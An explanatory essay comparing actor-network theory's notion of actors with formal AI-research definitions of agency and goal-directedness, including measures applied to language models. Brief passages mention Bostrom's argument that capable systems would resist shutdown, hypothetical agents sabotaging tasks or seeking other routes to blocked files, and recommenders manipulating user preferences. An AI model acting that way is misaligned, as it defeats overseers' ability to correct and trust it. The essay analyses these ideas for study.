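# Actor-network theory and whether AI systems are agents

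## What does actor-network theory say, and which claims about AI does it touch?

Actor-network theory (ANT) explains events by tracing the links among the people and things that take part in them. It belongs to science and technology studies, the field that examines how scientists and engineers work and how their results spread through society. ANT is best known, and most criticized, for its rule that things can act. A microbe or a door lock counts as an actor if it changes what happens, and the researcher describes it in the same vocabulary as the people around it. ANT's founders developed this approach in studies of laboratories, fisheries and sailing ships, decades before AI agents were sold, but it bears on the current dispute over whether AI systems do things themselves or only carry out what people do through them.

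### Where it came from

Actor-network theory (ANT) developed in Paris at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation, a research centre in the École des Mines, an engineering school. Madeleine Akrich, who joined the centre as a new engineering graduate and became one of ANT's main authors, tells its early history in *Drawing Bruno Together*, a set of recollections by Akrich, Dijstelbloem and colleagues (2023). In 1978 Bruno Latour, a philosopher who liked to do fieldwork, sought out Michel Callon, who worked at the centre. Callon remembers that within minutes they agreed to study the content of scientific practice. Four years later Callon found Latour a post at the school, and they worked together for about ten years. Latour brought the word "actant" from semiotics, the study of signs and stories, and Callon brought "translation", his word for how one actor redefines what others want and comes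 to speak for them. Their colleagues came from engineering, history, business schools, urban planning and almost any field except sociology, and the group was surprised that outsiders saw them as a dogmatic sect.

John Law, a British sociologist, visited the centre in those years and later ran the Lancaster University website that gathers most of ANT's bibliography. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Latour dates ANT's real start to three works, one each by Callon, Law and himself, that brought microbes, scallops, rocks and ships into social theory as participants.

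All of them were arguing against two habits of explanation. The first is to explain things by "society", treating a scientific result, a fashion or a machine as an expression of class interests or the spirit of the age. Latour thinks this is backwards, because society is the result of many particular ties holding and so is what needs explaining. He jokes that his school could borrow Margaret Thatcher's line that there is no such thing as society, though for very different reasons. The second habit is to explain events by technology alone, as if machines determined how people live. In the same book he describes how each habit provokes the other. A sociologist calls the steam engine a mere reflection of English capitalism, and even a broad-minded engineer responds by thumping the table and insisting on the weight of material constraints.

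### The speed bump

Latour set out his own account of technology in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and reworked it in *Pandora's Hope* (1999). The book's example of a speed bump best illustrates his vocabulary. A university wants drivers to slow down on campus, and instead of putting up signs, its engineers lay a ridge of concrete across the road, which the French call a sleeping policeman. Drivers who might have slowed down to protect students now slow down to protect their cars' suspension. Either way, the university gets slower traffic. The bump does the work of a police officer without intending anything.

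Each of the two habits of explanation leaves something out when applied to the speed bump. If the bump only expresses the university's authority, it is hard to see why anyone paid for concrete, since the university already had that authority and its signs had not been enough. If the concrete explains why cars slow down, we still have to explain why it was put on that road at that height, and that explanation has to include the engineers, the chancellor and the law.

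In ANT's terms the bump is an actant, meaning anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. Latour's test is whether the thing makes a difference to what some other agent does, and whether there is a trial by which someone could detect that difference. Cars behave differently when the bump is there, and anyone can stand by the road and check. Latour lists speed bumps with kettles, baskets and television remotes, and adds that none of these things "determine" what people do. A thing can also allow, encourage, suggest, hinder or forbid, and he is mostly interested in this range between full causation and no effect. He keeps the word "actor" for an actant that already has a recognisable shape in the story, such as "the sleeping policeman" or "the university".

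Because ANT demands a trial, an object that leaves no observable change for someone to report is not an actor in an ANT account. This is a problem because people stop noticing objects that work well. Drivers who cross the bump every day, for example, stop noticing it until it breaks something. Latour therefore advises researchers to study objects where they are still easy to notice, such as in design offices, in accidents, among newcomers struggling with unfamiliar equipment, and in old archives.

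"Network" means the chain of links through which an action passes. For the speed bump, the chain runs from the chancellor's wish through the engineers' drawing, the concrete and the car's springs to the driver's foot, and the wish changes at each step. The chain need not look like a net or carry a signal intact.

Latour distinguishes intermediaries from mediators, and calls this distinction his shibboleth. An intermediary passes on force or meaning without changing it, so you can predict its output from its input. A mediator changes what it carries. We could see the speed bump as an intermediary that simply delivers the speed limit. Seen as a mediator, it turns a rule about other people's safety into a worry about repair bills, and it also slows ambulances, which nobody at the university wanted. Latour counts a computer that works properly as a complicated intermediary, whereas an ordinary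 conversation can become a complex chain of mediators. A chatbot is a computer that people converse with, so it doesn't fit neatly with either example.

The last term is symmetry, ANT's rule that researchers describe humans and nonhumans in the same vocabulary. Suppose one driver slows for a sign near a school and another slows for a speed bump. Latour argues that the same road designers are behind both, so a study that treats the first driver's conduct as moral and social but explains the second's only by physics misses half of what the designers did. Many readers took him to mean that speed bumps and drivers are alike, which he did not, and by 2005 he had given up most of his talk of symmetry because of this misreading. He still refused to decide in advance that humans intend while things merely cause. He also rejected the opposite suspicion, that his objects were only symbols, telling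 the journalist David Berreby that a sleeping policeman, or speed bump, is not a sign and "will break your damn car."

### A method, with doubts about its name

None of this is a theory of what goes on inside an actor. In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) criticizes every part of the school's name. "Network" once suggested a series of transformations, but after the World Wide Web people took it to mean the opposite, instant access to unaltered information, which he calls "double click" information. He also objects to pairing "actor" with "network", especially with a hyphen, because the pair reminded sociologists of their old argument over whether individuals or structures run things, which he had wanted to avoid.

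Latour thought "theory" was the wrong word because he saw ANT as a crude method for learning from actors without deciding beforehand what they can do. He compared it to perspective drawing, which teaches a way to draw without dictating the subject. Its vocabulary, including words such as "association", was deliberately thin so that the people and things under study could supply the content. Six years later he withdrew his doubts, apologised in a footnote, and defended the whole expression, including the hyphen. He had come to see himself as an ant writing for other ants, after someone pointed out that the initials suited a blind, workaholic, trail-sniffing traveller.

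If ANT is only a method, researchers can use it to trace what a language model changes, and for whom, but not to determine whether the model has beliefs or wants. But Latour sometimes went beyond method. *On recalling ANT* treats subjectivity as something that circulates, which actors partly gain or lose as they join particular practices. *Pandora's Hope* goes further and attributes purpose and intention to institutions, not to objects or individual humans. These are claims about minds, or at least about where to look for what people usually attribute to minds, and a method for describing road furniture does not establish them. A writer can apply the method to AI without accepting these claims, so it matters a good deal whether a given argument relies on them.

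### Three claims about AI

Companies use "AI agent" to mean a model that uses tools over many steps to work on a task. For example, if asked to repair a faulty program, it reads the files, makes a change, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its prompts, memory and tools. Calling a system an agent in this sense doesn't establish whether it has agency in the philosophical sense, which has its own formal definitions. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. A coding agent that fails at its task is misaligned only if it keeps working towards something else, rather than simply crashing halfway, and the two cases are often hard to tell apart.

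The claims that ANT touches are about influence, autonomy and goals, and different people make them.

The influence claim is that AI systems make a difference of their own. Researchers who test whether chatbots shift people's opinions make this claim, as do many who study how offices and hospital wards change after adopting AI software. Someone who thinks a chatbot only relays the influence of its maker or user can accept every measured effect and still deny that the difference is the chatbot's own. In ANT's terms, that person treats the chatbot as an intermediary, while someone who accepts the claim treats it as a mediator.

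The autonomy claim is that AI systems act without continuing human direction. Companies that sell AI agents make this claim to praise their products, while safety researchers make it as a warning.

The strongest claim, about misaligned goals, is that AI systems steadily pursue, or will come to pursue, goals nobody gave them. It comes mainly from people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential version of the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a capable enough system would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever its final goal.

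The speed bump shows how different these claims are. It clearly has influence. It even has a thin sort of autonomy, since it keeps working after the engineers have gone home, and Latour describes it as a stand-in for its absent makers. But it has no goals that nobody gave it. It slows ambulances, which is unwanted, but it isn't trying to, and it would do nothing to follow them if the university moved their route. So evidence that an AI system has unwelcome effects, even large ones with nobody at the controls, does not yet bear on whether it has goals that nobody gave it.

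People often move from effects to goals, though, and *How Better to Register the Agency of Things* (Latour, 2024) describes a similar step in the sciences. Researchers first know a new entity only as a list of things it did in trials. Later they treat the list as the name of a substance with attributes, and use those attributes to infer what it will be able to do. People often take this step quickly with AI. A model does something in a test, and they soon describe it as the kind of system that does such things, or wants to. Latour's account allows the step, which is how lactic acid ferments became real things with known powers. The step is sound only if the trials were good enough to support the name.

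### Two opposed readings

ANT's own texts support two opposite conclusions about AI agents, sometimes within a few pages of each other.

On one reading of actor-network theory, there is no separate AI agent. *Pandora's Hope* argues that action is a property of associations, so it is airlines that fly, not Boeing 747s. By the same reasoning, it is a mistake to say that an AI agent booked a trip. A person's request, a model, a scaffold, an airline's website, a payment company and a data centre booked it together, and "agent" is the name people give to the whole when they stop looking at the parts. Any purpose the booking had also belongs to the whole. Latour says in the same chapter that he does not aim to take machines for social actors, which sounds like a warning against using the theory to support claims of machine agency.

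On the other reading, an AI agent does count as an agent. The same chapter says that agents can be nonhuman and that each can have goals, which engineers prefer to call "functions". *Reassembling the Social* calls objects full-blown actors. If a slab of concrete qualifies as an actor, a program that writes letters and spends money easily does too.

The reading that dissolves the AI agent also dissolves the programmer, because Latour holds that every actor, human or not, acts because many others make it act. This reading therefore cannot easily be used to show that people have agency and machines lack it. The reading that counts AI systems as actors also counts speed bumps as actors, so being an actor in this sense does not show that a system has beliefs or wants.

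Critics of ANT had split along much the same line by 1999. Some objected to its heroic, gorilla-like actors, and others to its dissolving humanity into a field of forces. Latour thought both had missed the point, because he regarded actor and network as two aspects of one phenomenon, like waves and particles. In arguments about AI, people do treat the two readings as rivals, for a practical reason. After an accident, someone who dissolves the AI system into its network will look first at the company, its contracts and its users, while someone who counts the system as an actor will also ask what it was doing and whether it would do it again.

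## How does an actor in this theory differ from an agent in AI research?

In actor-network theory, an actor is anything that changes what something else does. In AI research, an agent is roughly something that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. A speed bump is an actor because it makes drivers slow down, but it isn't an agent because it would stay the same height even if drivers began to accelerate at the sight of it. AI researchers have formalised this idea in several ways, and even something as simple as a thermostat is an agent under some definitions but not others.

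### Latour's two conditions

Latour's two conditions for an actant, a difference to another agent's action and a trial that can detect it, are easy to put in symbols, though he didn't use any. Let X be the thing and Y something that another agent does. Then X is an actant with respect to Y if

P(Y | X present) ≠ P(Y | X absent)

and someone can check. A shift in probability is enough, so a speed bump that slows two drivers in three qualifies. The formula contains nothing about X's insides. X need not choose anything, repeat anything or aim at anything.

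Latour would probably have disliked the notation because it needs a fixed list of Xs and Ys before the study starts, and he wanted researchers to find out along the way what belonged on the list. But he applied the standard strictly. In a dialogue in the same book, a student insists that a case study needs a context, and the professor replies that context is the sum of factors that make no difference. The standard therefore also excludes things. If a hospital buys scheduling software with a language model inside, and the staff get the same rota that the old spreadsheet would have given them, the model is not an actor in an ANT account of the rota.

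*Actor–Network Theory and methodology* (2014), by the sociologist Edwin Sayes, reviews what ANT's leading figures had written about nonhumans to work out what it means to say they have agency. Sayes calls the result a minimal conception of agency, which covers any entity that makes a difference to another entity or to a network. It leaves aside intention, subjectivity and free will, which most philosophers would put first. The sociologist Andrew Pickering thought ANT was wrong to leave these aside. Latour's site recommended the article in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT* (2014) as a balanced review of a topic that had produced a lot of obscurity.

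### Does a goal explain the behaviour better than a mechanism?

Many definitions of an agent in AI research start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways of predicting a system. On the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its parts and the laws of physics. On the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predict what such an agent would do. Dennett thought the intentional stance was justified when it predicts well.

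Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They compare two families of explanation for the same record of behaviour. "Devices" follow rules that map inputs to outputs. "Agents" choose whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. For each family, the calculation adds up how well every member predicted the behaviour, weighting each member by how plausible it was beforehand. If we call the totals M(device) and M(goal) and start from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

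P(agent | behaviour) = M(goal) / (M(goal) + M(device)).

Their test case was a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule used only the square in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move, and there are more than 100 trillion such rules. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by more than 900 to 1. It was still favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36, because so few aimless routes end there. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device explanation was strongly favoured. One run, in which the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, counted as agent-like only after the researchers allowed goals to change midway.

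The same paper goes through three of Dennett's examples informally. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola, so physics does better. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short. The policy network inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, picks a move by a fixed calculation over a huge list of numbers, with no planning. But "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than the list, so on this definition a system can be an agent without deliberating.

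The probability also depends on the observer's background knowledge and choice of candidate goals, which is why Orseau and colleagues call it subjective. Someone who had never thought of balloons as goals would get a different probability for the same triangle.

### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, it is perfectly suited to stopping the water, and a definition based on behaviour alone may classify it as an agent. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to make a profit is an agent under this definition because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers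 had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two probabilities swap and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

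To make this formal, Kenton and colleagues give each event in a causal diagram a companion variable for the rule that produces it. The mouse's move D has a decision rule, and the outcome U (cheese or no cheese) has a rule for how it depends on where the mouse ends up. D counts as a decision aimed at U if two things hold:

- With all other rules held fixed, changing the rule for U changes the rule for D, even if nothing further depends on U.
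- That change in D's rule no longer happens once D has no effect on anything.

The first condition separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. The mouse cares how slippery the ice is only because that affects its chance of getting cheese. The second condition rules out things that change for reasons unrelated to their consequences.

Before looking for agents, the procedure draws ordinary causal arrows by varying one thing, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether another thing changes. This is very close to Latour's criterion of whether something makes a difference and whether a trial can show it. Any variable with an arrow leaving it is therefore an actant, but only a few will also be decisions. ANT's test checks whether removing a thing changes the world, whereas the test for agents checks whether the thing itself responds to changes in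 the world.

The thermostat fails the causal test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still turn the heater on when the room was cold. Taken together, the thermostat and the process that created it do pass, since the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts, but the trained program, with its settings frozen, generally does not. They think this helps explain where simple agents get their goal-directedness. This resembles ANT in that the unit that has the goal now includes engineers.

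The test is harder to apply to a language model. Its internal settings, or weights, normally stay fixed after training, which seems to put it in the same category as the thermostat. But suppose someone swaps the effects of two commands on a computer that a coding agent is using. A competent agent will try one, see the wrong result and switch to the other. If "policy" means the complete mapping from everything the model has read so far to its next action, the policy hasn't changed, because the mapping already covered this case. If it means how the system goes about the task, the policy has changed. I would not trust a definition that depended on the first meaning, since a person's reactions over a few minutes also follow largely from dispositions she already had.

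The method's proof of correctness assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, and that an experimenter can alter any rule in the diagram and let the agent learn of the change. This is feasible for a mouse on a grid or a program in a simulator, but much less so for a chatbot with millions of users.

### How much does a goal help prediction?

Both of these definitions sort systems into agents and non-agents, though the Bayesian one attaches a probability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead defines goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it is optimising for that outcome.

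Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who knows nothing gives left and right a probability of one half each, and the natural logarithm of one half is −0.69. Someone who supposes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes can do better, giving 0.8 to the cheese side and 0.2 to the other. The average logarithm is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The gain, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. For many decisions the general formula is

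MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ],

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, D is each decision and n is the number of options. E is the average over what the system really does. π* is a prediction that assumes a certain level of success at the goal and is otherwise as random as possible, and the formula takes the level of success that predicts best.

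Two properties of this measure matter for the comparison with ANT. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero with respect to anything it cannot affect, so making a difference is necessary for goal-directedness but far from sufficient. The measure also gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same score as one that always runs to it. An AI system that reliably sabotaged its task would therefore score as high as one that reliably completed it, which is reasonable if the worry is that the system has some steady aim.

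The measure also has trouble separating ends from means. If a system can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate step, its score for the step is at least as high as its score for the outcome. Success at an easy goal is also weak evidence that a system is pursuing it. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best possible player's score for reaching the target fell, because many aimless players would also have ended up there. The score stayed high when they searched for whichever goal fitted best, because the player was heading for the nearest squares of the target and a narrower goal described that behaviour well. Such a search could in principle expose a goal nobody had specified. The paper's example is a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way.

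Language models expose the measure's main weakness, which is that the score depends on the outcomes chosen. If we allow odd enough goals, any system that behaves predictably is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, because we can always say its goal was to produce exactly what it produced. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against its own text would reveal little. We have to choose something in the world that the text affects, then run many different behaviours in that setting for comparison.

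### What researchers have measured in language models

Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, who worked on both the causal test and MEG, took a different route for language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

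Suppose random stacking gives a tower 15 cm high on average, a model's abilities would let it reach 18 cm, and it actually builds 17 cm. Its GD is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. A clumsy model can still get the full score of 1 by building as high as its abilities allow. The formula is designed this way because poor performance alone may reflect a lack of skill.

The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing each part of a job separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random error. It could take as many measurements as it liked and average them. The researchers also asked each model just to estimate a block's height. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and all eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro went ahead after measuring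 each block once, despite writing that it should probably measure more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

The tests used models that are now old and lacked the scaffolds of commercial AI agents, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which is some evidence that the formula measures a real property of a model. But the formula covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may also have trained their models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score could mean that a model pursues its goal half-heartedly or that it is also pursuing a second goal, and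 the formula cannot distinguish these cases.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grid mazes towards a goal square, and compared each move with the best available one. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so its success did not depend on the maze's orientation. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and opened the door in all 100 runs.

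Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, now useless, in place. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. In mazes with two equally short paths, one of which held a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without one (71.4% against 75.5%). A safety researcher might see this as a small goal that nobody gave the model, but a habit explains the result at least as well, since a key on the floor is nearly always worth having in stories and games. The model also left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door, which doesn't look like steady pursuit of a goal.

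The team also trained probes, small programs that try to recover information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Latour's criterion doesn't require any such evidence about what happens inside an actor. The evidence makes it more plausible that the instructed goal plays some causal role in the model, but a system that merely follows an instruction to go to the goal square could equally have a map of where it lies.

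### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that a system's behaviour does not settle whether it has a goal, or which goal it has. If there is no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese does as well by wandering at random as by doing anything else. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how goal-directed behaviour is, gives this mouse zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that it gives every other behaviour zero too, so the score does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we cannot tell a mouse that seeks black holes from one that doesn't. Describing the goal is a more practical problem. A mouse that eats cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry, and the same movements fit all three.

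They also consider two mice that watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other must work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's behaviour now depends on the other's, whereas the measures rely on diagrams that assume a single decision-maker whose surroundings do not respond strategically. Methods for several agents exist, but their calculations grow exponentially. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and they suggest studying goal-directed behaviour as something that emerges among many interacting agents. This view is fairly close to ANT, though they reach it from computer science.

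Others reach a similar view from mathematics. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats thermostats as worth studying "as if" they were agents, even if they lack something that true agents have. It reports that the formal conditions for treating a system as if it had consistent beliefs are rather weak. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

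This criticism weakens any claim that a system has a certain amount of goal-directedness, but it applies less to comparisons of how a system behaves under different conditions. We may never settle whether a mouse wants cheese or wants not to be hungry, but we can replace the cheese with bread and see whether it still comes. An engineer worried about an AI agent usually has a similarly specific question, such as whether it will look for another route to the same files after someone blocks the first one.

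### Levels between causing and intending

In 2002 the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer agreed with ANT that we should not decide in advance that people act and machines don't, but they thought a single threshold for agency was too crude. They distinguished three levels. At the lowest, something brings about a change. At the next, it could also have acted otherwise, to degrees that range from choosing among preset options to generating new ones. At the highest, we explain its conduct by its intentions. The levels also apply to people, who often act from routine without much intention. How far the highest level depends on people's readiness to describe a thing as having intentions is a separate question, which matters most for autonomy.

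The table applies each criterion to five cases. The thermostat entries under the Bayesian and causal tests follow the papers, and most of the other entries apply the definitions to cases that the sources do not discuss.

| Case | ANT: does it make a detectable difference? | Bayesian: does a goal explain it better than a mechanism? | Causal: would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | MEG: how far does a goal predict it? | Level of agency |
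|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | Yes | No | No, though its engineers would | Zero, as it makes no choices | Causes change |
| Thermostat | Yes | Borderline | No, though its designers would | High for room temperature | Causes change, perhaps slightly more |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, for winning | Only if it gets the new rules | High for winning, zero for anything its moves cannot affect | Could act otherwise |
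| A chatbot's single reply | Only if someone acts on it | Too little behaviour to judge | No, as the text is finished | Uninformative for its own words, untested for the reader's conduct | Causes change |
| Tool-using AI agent | Yes | Usually, for the task it has been given | Often, within a task | Depends on the outcome chosen | Could act otherwise, with intention in dispute |

The definitions disagree about the thermostat. MEG gives it a high score, since "keep the room near 20 degrees" predicts every switch it makes. The causal test rejects it because it would keep switching the same way after someone rewired the heater. MEG does not detect this because it measures behaviour only under normal conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a test with interventions, like that of Kenton and colleagues, might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the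 behaviour.

Suppose the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a win. A chess engine that searches ahead would start playing for stalemate as soon as someone typed the new rule into its program. Without that update, it would go on avoiding stalemate in winning positions. Typing in the rule might count as informing the engine or as rebuilding it, and whether the engine counts as an agent depends on which of these it is.

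A chatbot's single reply is a text. It can make a great difference, for example by giving bad medical advice that someone follows, but it cannot adapt. The system that wrote it might, though one reply is not enough to tell. We would need to know, for instance, whether the system would have written something else if it had learned that its reader would do the opposite of whatever it recommended.

All five cases can be actants. Showing that an AI system changed a decision, a vote or a company's accounts therefore supports the claim that it has influence, but not the claims that it is autonomous or has goals. The speed bump also has influence in this sense. A system that fails every AI definition of an agent may still be the most important actor in an actor-network analysis. For example, a frozen scoring model that sorts job applications does not adapt, but thousands of people may rewrite their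 CVs because of it.

The AI definitions do not establish autonomy either. A tool-using agent that follows its user's typed instructions exactly, with the user approving each step, could score perfectly on Everitt and colleagues' formula, because goal-directedness concerns the link between behaviour and outcome, not human supervision. The definitions come closest to supporting the claim about misaligned goals, because they let us compare the goal a system was given with another goal that fits its behaviour better. But the second goal supports the claim only if it keeps predicting what the system does when circumstances change, and the key in the maze does not meet that standard.

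### Was the criterion ever meant to rank agents?

A defender of ANT can reply that this comparison is unfair because the criterion is meant to guide what a researcher includes in a description, not to grade what is included. Sayes's reading supports this, since he places the claim about nonhuman agency within ANT's wider method. So does Latour's complaint, in *On recalling ANT*, that social scientists move restlessly between close-up studies and large structures. When they study a face-to-face encounter, they find that much of what shapes it was already in place or came from far away, so they look elsewhere. With ANT's criterion, they can follow those links without first settling who the real agent is. This is useful when the conversation alone doesn't explain a chatbot's answer.

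The reply is mostly right, but it doesn't fully describe Latour's practice. His distinction between mediators and intermediaries, and his range of effects from allowing to forbidding, both sort actants into kinds, and his accounts depend on them. He lacks a distinction between a thing that diverts someone and a thing that would keep trying to divert them by other means if its first attempt failed. An ANT account could still record this difference. An observer of a coding agent could note that its first command failed, that it tried a second and then a third, and that all three would have produced the same file. The observer could also cause the failure deliberately, since ANT researchers welcome trials, and this would be something close to the causal test.

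So the method can include evidence about goals, but nothing in the criterion prompts anyone to collect it. And if the criterion was never meant to rank agents, as the reply holds, then nobody can cite it to show either that an AI agent has the same kind of agency as a person or that it is no more of an agent than a speed bump.

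## Should humans and machines be described in the same terms?

Even if ANT's criterion only guides a researcher's description, the researcher must still choose verbs for what people and machines do. Under the symmetry rule, a sociologist may use the same words for a programmer and a coding agent, writing that each tried a command, saw it fail and gave up. Sociologists have argued since the early 1990s over whether this is good social science, whether it misdescribes human beings, and whether it excuses the people behind the machine from responsibility. Progress in AI affects each of these worries differently.

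### Can a sociologist say what a scallop did?

The dispute began when *Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992) objected to studies by Callon and Latour. Callon's account of an attempt to farm scallops off Brittany gave the scallops a part in the outcome alongside the fishermen and the scientists. Latour had written about the mechanism that shuts a door behind people who forget to. The paper's title refers to a game in which children run across a road in front of traffic and the last to cross wins. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science were playing a similar game with relativism, each school daring the others to doubt more.

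Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, restates Collins and Yearley's objection as a dilemma. A sociologist can report what scientists say about scallops, in which case she is studying people and their accounts. Or she can say what the scallops did, but then she has to rely on the marine biologists, who have the instruments she lacks. Sociologists of science set out to examine how scientists come to be believed, and those who use the scientists' conclusions to explain events have stopped doing that. Collins and Yearley concluded that sociologists should grant agency to humans and none to the material world.

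Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied in the same volume to the charge that they were bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. For them, symmetry was a rule for the analyst's vocabulary and did not imply that scallops are like fishermen. They modelled it on semiotics: a character in a story can turn from a thing into a person, or from a real being into a figment, and a scientific entity can change its standing in the same way. Pickering, who offers this reading, warns that he isn't sure he has understood their position and suspects that many of their critics and admirers haven't either. The critics, Collins and Yearley (1992), responded with *Journey into space*, whose title seems to tease the French pair for adding an extra axis to a diagram of nature and society.

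Both sides were defending a rule of method. Collins's rule, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, was that the analyst should treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it". The words "as though" mean that someone can follow this rule while fully believing that scallops are real. So the two rules have to be compared by what they let a researcher find out.

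Suppose a sociologist studies a law firm whose AI agent missed a clause in a contract. Under Collins's rule, she reports what the lawyers, the engineers and the vendor say about the miss. Under Latour and Callon's rule, she can also write about what the agent did. Here she is better off than Callon was with his scallops, because she can give the agent the same contract fifty times and count the misses without asking an expert. But to find out why it misses the clause, she will probably need the model's weights and training records, which the company that sells it usually keeps private. The dilemma is then worse than it was for scallops, because she depends on a company with a commercial interest in the agent.

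Unlike the scallops, the agent will also offer an explanation if she asks. She has to check it against what the agent does before recording it as the cause, because a model's words can differ from its behavior, as they did in the tower-building test by Everitt and colleagues.

### Machines that act without aiming at anything

Pickering took a position between the two camps. He agreed with ANT that things act, and thought that sociologists who deny it can't make sense of a laboratory, where humans "conspicuously do not call all the shots". But he thought Latour and Callon had retreated by appealing to semiotics. ANT was attractive because it took machines seriously as things that do something, and treating an actant as a character in a text returns us to studying texts. An AI agent that deletes a customer's database has deleted it whether or not anyone writes about it. The historians of science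 Simon Schaffer and Steven Shapin objected from the other side that only something with intentions can have agency. Pickering disagreed, and quoted William Whewell, who in 1841 wrote of work done by "various agencies", among them men, horses, water, wind and steam.

Pickering's way out of the dilemma was to pay attention to time. Before an experiment works, the scientist doesn't know what the apparatus will do either, so the sociologist has no finished expert opinion to borrow. She can follow the attempts as they happen. Pickering's example is Donald Glaser, the University of Michigan physicist who invented the bubble chamber.

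In the early 1950s physicists wanted to study strange particles, which rarely turned up in their detectors. The usual detector was a cloud chamber, a tank of vapour in which a passing particle leaves a trail of droplets. Glaser reasoned that a denser substance would catch more particles, and he tried several liquids and solids that recorded nothing. In 1952 he got tracks from a superheated liquid, which boils along the particle's path when the pressure drops. He then tried to detect cosmic rays. Because they arrive at random, he wired the chamber so that a passing ray would trigger it, but he got no tracks. He concluded that the tracks vanished faster than the chamber could expand, so he turned to particle accelerators, where the particles arrive on schedule. There he built a larger chamber filled with xenon, which worked only after he added ethylene, as colleagues at Los Alamos had suggested.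 That success led physicists to drop the theory of bubble formation that Glaser had been using.

Pickering calls each of these blocks a "resistance" and each response to it an "accommodation". He named the back-and-forth after the mangle, the old device for squeezing water out of washing. The chamber has agency in this account, since no human decides whether or where tracks appear. But Pickering deliberately breaks ANT's symmetry. He says humans imagine future states and then try to bring them about, and he saw no reason to think that DNA or television sets do this. We can explain why a bubble chamber makes tracks without giving it a purpose, but we can't explain Glaser's years of tinkering unless he had a goal.

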